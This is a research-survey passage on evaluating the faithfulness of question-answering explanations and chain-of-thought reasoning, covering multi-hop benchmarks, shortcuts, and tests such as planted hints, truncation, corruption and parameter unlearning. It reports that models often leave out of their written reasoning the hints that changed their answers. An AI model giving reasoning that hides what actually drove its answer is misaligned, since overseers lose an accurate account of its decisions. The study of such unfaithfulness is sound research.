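Most question answering models have no named modules, but people can still mark the parts of a text needed to answer a question. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions this way. They showed crowd workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that needed both and to mark the sentences that determine the answer. Developers can use these sentences to train a model to select evidence and to test whether it selects the right sentences.

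One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The bridge entity is the singer Andrew Wood, the answer is Malfunkshun, and the data set lists five supporting sentences in two paragraphs. But the paragraph about Malfunkshun's only album mentions that the band's singer was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990, so a model could answer from two sentences of that paragraph. If it had also learned to predict which sentences crowd workers mark, it would still list all five.

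This can happen because many models predict the answer and the supporting sentences with separate output layers. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined one such model. The sentences it selected matched those marked by people with an F1 score of 79.3 percent, but 11.6 percent of its answers came from sentences it hadn't selected. It also selected sentences unrelated to its answer.

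Schuff and colleagues then built a model that selects sentences first and sets the vectors for all the others to zero before it looks for the answer. Only 1.5 percent of its answers lay outside the selected sentences. Its agreement with the marked sentences was 80.1 percent, almost the same as before, even though its evidence and answers were much more closely connected. The new design reduced answer F1 from 63.8 to 60.0. Its answers may still depend partly on the discarded sentences, because the model reads the whole text before selecting, and the vectors for the selected sentences can carry information from the rest. Deleting sentences from the input is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on them.

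Marked sentences are also a poor standard for judging the explanation of a wrong answer. If a model selects exactly the sentence that caused its mistake, the selection explains the mistake well but scores zero.

### Systems that have to build a proof

Another approach is to make the system produce its reasoning as a condition of answering. Entailer, the system of Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, turns each possible answer into a statement and looks for premises that would prove it. For "A suit of armor conducts electricity", it generates "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity". The same language model then scores whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows. The score for a proof of statement $H$ from premises $p_i$ is

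$$s_r(H) = s_e(P \vdash H) \prod_i s(p_i),$$

where $s_e$ is the score for the inference and $s(p_i)$ is the score for each premise.

Suppose the model gives the statement about armour a direct score of 0.60, the premises 0.98 and 0.97, and the inference 0.95 (these numbers are made up). The proof then scores 0.90, which is higher than 0.60, so Entailer keeps it. It tries to prove the premises in the same way and stops when a proof no longer improves on the direct score. Finally, it chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

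Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it, and truthful if the model itself rates the premises as true. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" in a different sense. Entailer's proofs determine which answer it selects, so they correctly describe that last stage. They don't describe how an 11-billion-parameter network arrived at a score of 0.98 for a premise, which could involve shortcuts. The search also begins with the answer. An early version, set to prove that rabbits have six legs, offered the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. Entailer relies on its scoring step to reject such proofs.

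Producing visible proofs barely changed accuracy. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Entailer answered 75.2 and 75.4 percent correctly, compared with 75.2 and 74.1 percent when the model scored the answers directly. It was slow, however, taking about six minutes for a question with four options. Using either the proof or the direct score, whichever was more confident, brought no significant gain and lost the guarantee for 16.8 and 14.2 percent of questions. Annotators who compared 100 of Entailer's short proofs with explanations from an earlier system, Macaw, judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs and 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. However, all of these proofs were for correct answers. When Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and direct scoring got right, they attributed 47 percent of the errors to faulty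 reasoning, often a "proof" that nearly repeated its conclusion.

*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents FAME, a system that works forwards from a collection of science facts. At each step it can retrieve facts, combine some into a new conclusion, or stop. Before choosing, it tries out possible continuations and favours the actions that led to well-supported proofs. It answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for the best earlier method of this kind. People judged 46 percent of its proofs valid throughout, compared with 24 percent for a small version of Entailer and 14 percent for the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, although 92 percent of ChatGPT's answers were correct.

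Hong and colleagues also measured how often correct reasoning differs from the annotated proof. They examined 100 proofs that FAME generated in training and its automatic checker approved. Of these, 61 matched the annotated proof, 30 were different but valid, and 9 were invalid. A test that accepted only the annotated proof would have rejected about a third of the valid ones. The checker had already filtered these proofs, so the share may differ for ordinary output, but the problem applies to any benchmark with one reference solution per question.

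### Step benchmarks since 2025

Recent benchmarks mostly apply the same idea to steps that language models write out. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, compiled reference steps for 6,372 questions about images. Four models proposed the steps, a fifth checked them, and a trained annotator reviewed the result. The benchmark counts a model's step as a match if its sentence embedding (a vector representing its meaning) is similar enough to that of a reference step. Agreement with the reference steps again did not always rise with accuracy. GPT-5 answered 58.0 percent of questions correctly with a step F1 of 0.61, while GPT-5-mini answered 55.6 percent correctly with a step F1 of 0.77.

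Precision was well above recall for 19 of 20 models, and Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking. Much of the gap may come from the models writing fewer steps than the references contain. GPT-5 wrote 5.3 steps on average and the references have 11.6, so it could not have matched most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model whose precision was not well above its recall, wrote 17.1. The matching is also lenient. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small model, answered only a quarter of the questions correctly, but 96 percent of its steps matched a reference step.

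Pham, Le and Luu (*GRACE*, 2026) had people judge the steps directly, without a reference solution, which leaves room for valid reasoning that nobody wrote down in advance. Annotators marked whether the supplied text supported each of 2,044 steps in 437 chains of reasoning. They agreed well (Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer. The rate may differ for ordinary questions, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed.

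They call this property context faithfulness and distinguish it from process faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect the model's computation. When a model answers from its parametric knowledge and writes down the fact it used, the step may reflect that computation accurately, but it counts as unsupported if the fact isn't in the text. A model could also write steps that the text fully supports even though its answer was determined before it wrote them.

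Pham and colleagues also used their labels for training, as Subramanian and colleagues had done with modules. Rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its answers improved the answers but lowered the average support for its steps from 67.7 to 63.6 percent. Adding a reward for supported steps raised average support to 74.6 percent and improved the answers further. Answer-only rewards had less consistent effects in larger models, where support rose slightly at 4 billion parameters and fell by about two points at 8 billion. Language models, not people, scored the steps in this experiment, and one of them had also helped label the data behind the step reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the trained models learning to produce steps that this model scores highly, although scores from a second model, whose family had also contributed labels, showed similar gains.

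## Testing a model by changing the question or the evidence

Researchers can check whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence by removing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. They need only the model's answers and, for some tests, the probabilities it assigns to those answers, so they can do this without looking inside the model.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales, the pieces of text that an explanation picks out as the basis for an answer. If $x$ is the whole input, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the model's original answer, then

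$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the answer's probability when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a low score is good, even though the name suggests the opposite.

Suppose a model reads "Spiders spin webs. Spiders have eight legs. Ants have six legs." and is asked "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" It gives "eight" a probability of 0.96. The question stays in place throughout, and the numbers are made up.

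| Rationale | $p$ without it | $p$ with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences about spiders | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Spiders have eight legs | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Spiders spin webs | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

The sentence about webs has little effect on this model's answer. The model may have learned in training that spiders spin webs, and so may still have identified the spider. Or it may have associated webs with eight legs, or picked the first number in the passage. The scores are the same in each case, because they measure how much the answer depends on a piece of text, not how the model uses it. They can also miss a dependence. If the passage gave the number of legs twice, removing either sentence alone would change little, even if the model had relied on that one.

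Many explanation methods score every word instead of selecting a rationale. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and averaged the results. They tested three methods on MultiRC, a set of reading questions that require information from several sentences. One, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of the input. They measured agreement with human annotations by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the words that people marked rank near the top.

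| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random order | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with people, but removing its highest-ranked words affected the prediction hardly more than removing random ones. Of the three methods, LIME agreed least with people but had by far the best scores on the other two measures. (Its negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text.) These results illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, though LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by altering the input and observing the prediction.

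### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to these scores is that deleting text produces inputs unlike any the model was trained on. If the probability of "eight" falls from 0.96 to 0.30, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may just be responding badly to the gap in the text. Removing scattered words often makes the text unreadable, which is less common when whole sentences are removed.

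Inputs in e-SNLI, one of ERASER's data sets, average only 16 words. The model's confidence fell by an average of 0.49 when DeYoung and colleagues kept only randomly chosen words, and by 0.58 when they kept only the words with the most attention. These scores don't show whether attention picked worse words than chance did or left the model with fragments less like the inputs it was trained on.

Comparing each method with random deletion helps because both damage the text, though perhaps not equally. ROAR, an earlier method, retrains the model on shortened inputs. This makes the inputs familiar to the model, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining, and it may have learned to use clues that the original ignored. A compromise is to train the original model briefly on a few shortened inputs, so that it gets used to them without changing much. Researchers tried this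 on HotpotQA, the benchmark of questions that crowd workers each wrote from two Wikipedia articles.

### Shortcuts in multi-hop benchmarks

In its standard form, HotpotQA gives the model ten paragraphs, the two that the question was written from and eight distractors. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that couldn't combine paragraphs. It read each one separately, proposed an answer, and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. Its final answer came from the paragraph where that probability was lowest. The model reached an F1 score of 67.1, when the best published systems scored just below 70.

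One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. The model is meant to find that the reserve protects bonobos and then look up their former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can answer without reading about the reserve. People can also skip a step like this. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and a second group scored 82.1 without one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs.

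Min and colleagues then examined 100 of these bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed two hops. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the distractors were weak, as with the bonobo, and 26 contained redundant conditions. For example, a question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, which is unnecessary because the company had only one founder. Eight were never two-hop questions, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

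Harder distractors were not enough to make the questions require two hops. Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs that their single-paragraph model mistook for ones containing the answer, and the model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on similar distractors, it recovered to 60.1, so most of the loss came from the distractors being unfamiliar.

These results show that a model could do well on HotpotQA without connecting facts, but not that the leading models did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for any model. The test checks for what they called disconnected reasoning, in which a model can get the right output by combining results from separate parts of the evidence, none of which contains all the supporting facts. If $C$ is the full set of paragraphs and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two supporting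 ones, the test runs the model on $C \setminus f_1$ and on $C \setminus f_2$ and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is right, the model didn't need the two paragraphs together.

Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question about which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began. If only one paragraph mentions a country gaining independence, a model can answer "India" without finding the year 1947. XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but they attributed only 17.5 of those points to connecting facts. A much simpler recurrent network got about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from better disconnected reasoning, or answering without connecting the facts.

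Here they also tried the brief training on shortened inputs, fine-tuning the models on 1 percent and then 5 percent of the examples, and the results barely changed. They also checked a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the test as on the original questions. Unfamiliar inputs therefore probably don't explain the finding.

A remaining weakness is that a model that can answer without a paragraph may still use it when it is there. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is unfair to a model that fills in a missing fact from knowledge stored in its parameters and connects it correctly. To make shortcuts less useful, they added copies of each question with a supporting paragraph missing and gave no credit unless the model recognised which versions had enough evidence. The score a model could get through disconnected reasoning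 fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Right about the whole, wrong about the parts

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, changed the question instead of removing evidence. They used an automatic system to split HotpotQA questions into two parts, had people check 1,000 of the results, and gave three leading models the whole question and each part.

In one example, a model was asked when Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it wrongly named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably matched the band's name to nearby words in the text and taken the year from there.

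The models got at least one part wrong in 49.8 to 60.4 percent of the questions they answered correctly. That count requires an exact match, so "1986 to 2013" is wrong if the reference answer is "from 1986 to 2013". With looser matching, the range is still about 38 to 49 percent. Some failures may be due to the wording of the shorter questions, since a model that can answer a long question can't necessarily answer one worded differently. But the models most often failed on the first part alone, which fits the idea that they had skipped the first hop.

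### MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions by taking single-hop questions from existing data sets and joining two if the answer to one appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

They kept a pair only if trained models could not answer the second question with the name blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), even with the right paragraph among ten, and could not answer the first question without any text. Only 26.5 percent of the candidate second questions remained. The final data set has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors come from paragraphs that support other questions, so a model can't recognise the relevant paragraphs by their style.

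If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $k$ steps right with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 0.81 for two hops and 0.66 for four. A model that answers only the last step, without the earlier results, succeeds with a probability $r$ that doesn't depend on $k$. A benchmark should keep $r$ below $p^k$, or this shortcut will succeed at least as often as reasoning through every step.

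Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which combines facts using hand-written rules. They trained models on about 20,000 questions from each dataset.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that doesn't see the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
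| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The best full model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue. It split each question into parts and answered them in turn, and its score fell from 57.9 on two-hop questions to 28.1 on four-hop ones. A model that answered in one go scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. One would expect such even scores from a model that often skips to the last step, though Trivedi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

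The precautions kept the one-paragraph model's score much lower. It rose from 32.0 to 59.2 without the filter for disconnected pairs. Dividing the questions at random into training and test sets, so that the same single-hop questions could appear in both, raised it to 85.1. The model scored only 2.3 on a stricter version that pairs every question with an unanswerable copy.

MuSiQue reduces shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering on the finished questions with newly trained models, 21 percent of the second questions failed. More capable models may also find clues that the filtering models missed, or already know the facts. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests whether models can answer the benchmark's 2,417 development questions directly from the paragraphs.

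### Questions answered from memory

Tang and colleagues' results also contain the opposite failure. When a model got both parts right, it still got the whole question wrong in about 9 to 18 percent of cases. With no passage to read, this failure is much more common. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, credit Press and colleagues with documenting it in GPT-3 models and naming it the compositionality gap:

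$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, whole question wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}.$$

If a model can correctly supply both facts needed for each of 100 questions and answers 60 of them correctly, the gap is 40 percent. Counting only questions for which the model can supply both facts separates a failure to combine facts from a lack of them.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The models saw ten examples and then had to complete another. In the Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. Models that reason in writing had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o.

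Shortcuts can make the gap look too small, because every right answer counts as a success however the model reached it. For example, a model that associates webs with eight legs would appear to have combined two facts even if it had not.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude questions where another well-known relation links the first term to the answer. Their running example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson was also born in the United States, so a model could answer correctly just by associating her with the country.

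They built their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and applied several further filters:

- They removed a question if any name for its first term and any name for its answer appeared in the same document, in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents.
- They removed questions whose wording gave away the bridge entity, as the name "University of Washington" does for the United States.
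- They asked each model a version with the key information missing, such as "the year the person was born". If the model still gave the right answer, they didn't count the question for that model.
- They excluded replies that wrote out the intermediate step or listed several answers.

Yang and colleagues narrowed about 100,000 candidates to 7,232 questions. The document collection is only a stand-in for commercial models' training data, which is secret, but the main results held when they also used Google Search to check for co-occurrences.

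They then measured how often a model answered the whole question correctly when it knew both facts, which is one minus the compositionality gap on the filtered questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 41 models, scored 8.4 percent. GPT-4o scored 7.6 percent, but 92.8 percent when it could write out its reasoning. On similar questions without the precautions, scores were about three times as high on average.

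The overall figures conceal a large difference between bridge entities:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The average is low mainly because almost all the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries may have appeared more often in the training data, either together or already combined. Most of the country questions are about universities, whose names may also hint at their location, even after the obvious cases are removed. That would make the first hop easier, but the model would still need the second hop to get from the country to, say, its national anthem.

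Yang and colleagues also examined the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used. In 85 percent of them, the first term and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public training corpus. A right answer to one of those questions is therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning. Models didn't necessarily take a shortcut on all of them, though, since two names can share a document without the model learning a link between them.

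The clearest positive evidence came from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its training data is public, so Yang and colleagues could check that the first term and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions for which the model learned both facts and wasn't likely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of these cases, it learned both facts before it began to answer the whole question correctly. Researchers can completely control which terms appear together by fine-tuning models on invented facts, though models seem to combine such facts less well than those they learned in pretraining.

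### Newer models

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to chain unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but texts are unlikely to mention Tesla and radon together. A test from January 2026 uses many such questions, built from facts such as the order in which US states joined the union and the winners of Nobel Prizes and Oscars.

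Each type of question in the test has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The test also avoids descriptions such as "the 17th US president", which are so familiar that they almost work as names and would turn two hops into one. Claude Opus 4.5 knew nearly all the facts it needed, answering 99.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8 percent of the chained ones correctly.

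| Answering immediately | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Models have improved substantially since GPT-4, but not uniformly, as the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The prompts behind the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more token positions to compute with before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions, while Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 percent. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect to adding the numbers. How well a model combines facts without writing out its reasoning therefore depends on the prompt, and a test without such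 additions may underestimate this ability.

Gemini 3 Pro's result is also uncertain because its written reasoning can't be turned off. The test discouraged reasoning in its prompt and counted any reply containing reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could have gone unreported, but then the model should have done better on four-hop questions, which are easy with written steps.

How two models compare can also depend on which facts a test includes. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53 percent.

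Later in 2026, Detkov, Karish and colleagues' *ImplicitHop* tested 15 models with downloadable weights on chains of one to six Wikidata facts, with reasoning turned off. It counted only chains for which the model knew every fact. In the main results, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12 percent of those with four or more hops. Shortcuts may account for some of the right answers, because the researchers removed chains with direct links in Wikidata but didn't search documents for co-occurrences.

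The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and added 16 other chains as distractors. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94 percent of three-hop ones, but they scored between 4 and 29 percent at six hops. With the real names, which let the models use both the prompt and their memory, six-hop scores rose to between 36 and 71 percent.

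But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the three models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of named relations, because the model also has to check that no shorter route exists.

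Smaller models can fail on much easier questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 percent. No model reliably beat that, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, though the largest transformers reached about 50 percent without background text around the sentences. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* handle two-hop chains in the prompt without difficulty, so the ability probably emerges late, and a small model's failure is poor evidence about what its design could do with more training.

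## Testing whether written reasoning describes the computation

Models that fail at multi-hop questions when they must answer immediately often succeed when they can write out their reasoning first. GPT-4o did so on questions that Yang and colleagues had filtered to remove shortcuts. This improvement doesn't establish that the written reasoning describes how the model gets its answer. Some of the benefit could come from the extra token positions, since even meaningless numbers in the prompt can help.

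Suppose a model writes, "The animal that spins webs is a spider. Spiders have eight legs. The answer is 8." This reasoning could be unfaithful in two ways. The model may have linked webs with eight legs while reading the question, and would have answered "8" whatever reasoning it wrote. Or the answer may depend on something the reasoning leaves out, such as a remark in the prompt that the user thinks the answer is 8.

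Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a remark in the prompt may lead a model to write a one-sided argument, and the model may then base its answer on that argument. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the answer depends on the written steps, but those steps would not reveal that the remark influenced them.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether written reasoning omits an influence by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. They ask each question with and without the hint, select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the mention rate is 20 percent.

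Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their hints was a set of example questions with the answer options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). Such cues biased the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning, as Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

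A low mention rate is good evidence that the explanations are incomplete, because the comparison shows that the hints changed the answers. (Any single switch could be chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice.) A high rate would be less informative, because it would show that a model's explanations mention the kinds of hint researchers plant, but not that they mention influences nobody thought to test, such as a learned association between webs and eight legs.

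### Cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it

Other tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after ten, it probably didn't depend on the other nine. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. If "Spiders have eight legs" is changed to "Spiders have six legs" and the model then answers "6", the answer depends on that sentence.

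An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model that still answers "8" may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it from its parametric knowledge. Tutek and colleagues point out that a changed answer can mislead too, because a model that normally relies on its own knowledge may prioritize a false statement in its context.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined cutting and corrupting. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much confidence the model lost in the right answer. Their measure of confidence, $LD$, is the score of the correct answer token minus the highest score of any other token, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores so that different models are comparable. The loss is then

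$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, meaning the model was more confident with the damaged reasoning.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 examples per task. On arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both averaged above 96 on NLDD, so their answers depended almost completely on the written steps. On chains of logical deductions, the averages were 84.3 for Llama and 20.6 for DeepSeek. Gemma-2-9B answered 99 percent of the deduction problems correctly, but its average NLDD was −52.5.

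Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed its answers before writing the steps, which then interfered with them. That would explain the high accuracy. But the corrupted reasoning is also shorter, and a model may be more confident in a true-or-false answer after a short argument than after a long one. Comparing the corrupted reasoning with error-free reasoning cut at the same point could help distinguish these explanations.

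The effect of an error also varied with its position. It peaked 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, at step 5 of 6 in the arithmetic problems, and errors in later steps had little or even negative effect. Ye and colleagues call the peak the reasoning horizon and describe it as a transition from active reasoning to formatting after the fact. Because they define the horizon as the position with the largest average effect, some decline after it is inevitable. The size of the decline, to below 20 percent of the peak, is more informative, but the model may not have finished computing by then. A model can ignore a faulty last step and still be using its written reasoning if the earlier steps contain everything the answer requires.

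### Removing a step from the parameters

Deleting a sentence from the written reasoning leaves the same information in the model's parameters, so Tutek and colleagues tried to remove it from the parameters. They had a model write its reasoning and answer a multiple-choice question, then split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they started again from the original model and adjusted its parameters until the sentence became less probable. They then asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning, so that the text couldn't supply what they had removed.

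The adjustment changed only the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. It targeted only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because removing whole sentences had often damaged the models' ability to write reasoning.

Tutek and colleagues define two scores. Let $M$ be the original model, $M^{(i)}$ the model after the removal of step $i$, and $y$ and $y^{(i)}$ their answers. Then

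$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y^{(i)} \neq y \text{ for at least one step } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)}).$$

A chain's hard score is 1 if it contains a step whose removal changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. A step's soft score is the drop in the original answer's probability when that step is removed. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.80, and removing "Spiders have eight legs" reduces this to 0.25 and changes the answer to "6". That step's soft score is 0.55, and the chain's hard score is 1. If removing the sentence about webs reduces the probability only to 0.78, that sentence's soft score is 0.02.

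The table shows the percentage of chains for which the answer changed, with Lanham and colleagues' method of inserting a mistake for comparison. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, step removed | ARC-Challenge, mistake inserted | StrategyQA, step removed | StrategyQA, mistake inserted |
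|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40 | 16 | 31 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 31 | 71 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 32 | 48 | 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 | 28 | 22 | 50 |

In 12 of 16 comparisons across four data sets and four models, removing a step changed more answers than inserting a mistake did. Tests that alter only the text may therefore miss some of the reasoning that a model relies on.

Tutek and colleagues call their percentages a lower bound on faithfulness. When the answer doesn't change, the explanation may be unfaithful, but the removal may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer. For example, a model that has learned both that spiders have eight legs and that all arachnids do could lose the first fact and still answer "8".

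The lower bound holds only if the changed answers result from removing the right information. To check for unintended changes, Tutek and colleagues tested each altered model on 20 other questions from the same data set. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, 98.3 percent of those answers stayed the same, and accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 63.9 to 63.8 percent. But a chain has about five steps, and it counts as faithful if removing any one of them changes the answer. If each removal had a 1.7 percent chance of changing the answer by accident, about 8 percent of chains would count as faithful for that reason alone, well below the reported 40 percent. For Mistral on questions about sports, the same calculation gives about 23 percent, compared with a reported 45 percent. The 23 percent is probably too high, because some of the sports questions share facts, so a precise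 removal could rightly affect several of them.

Some steps also state the answer. Removing "The answer is 8" may well make the model less likely to answer "8", but this is little evidence of whether it used "spider" as an intermediate step. The soft scores help here because they show which steps matter. Participants' ratings of how well individual steps supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with these scores, or 0.27 after excluding steps whose removal made the original answer more probable. A step that looks important to a reader may therefore have little effect on the model.

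The test is also restricted to questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, because only then is it reasonable to assume that the model reasons similarly in both cases. This excludes questions where written reasoning changes the answer.

### When a model computes its answer

If a model has computed the answer before it starts writing, the answer should be recoverable from its hidden states at that point. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a value from a hidden state. The test used arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?". The model was given three solved examples and then wrote out the steps, finding C, then B, then A.

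Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, token position and variable, and tested each one on sums absent from its training data. The table shows the highest accuracy any probe reached for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the model began to write.

| Variable | Operations needed | Before writing | During writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
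| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

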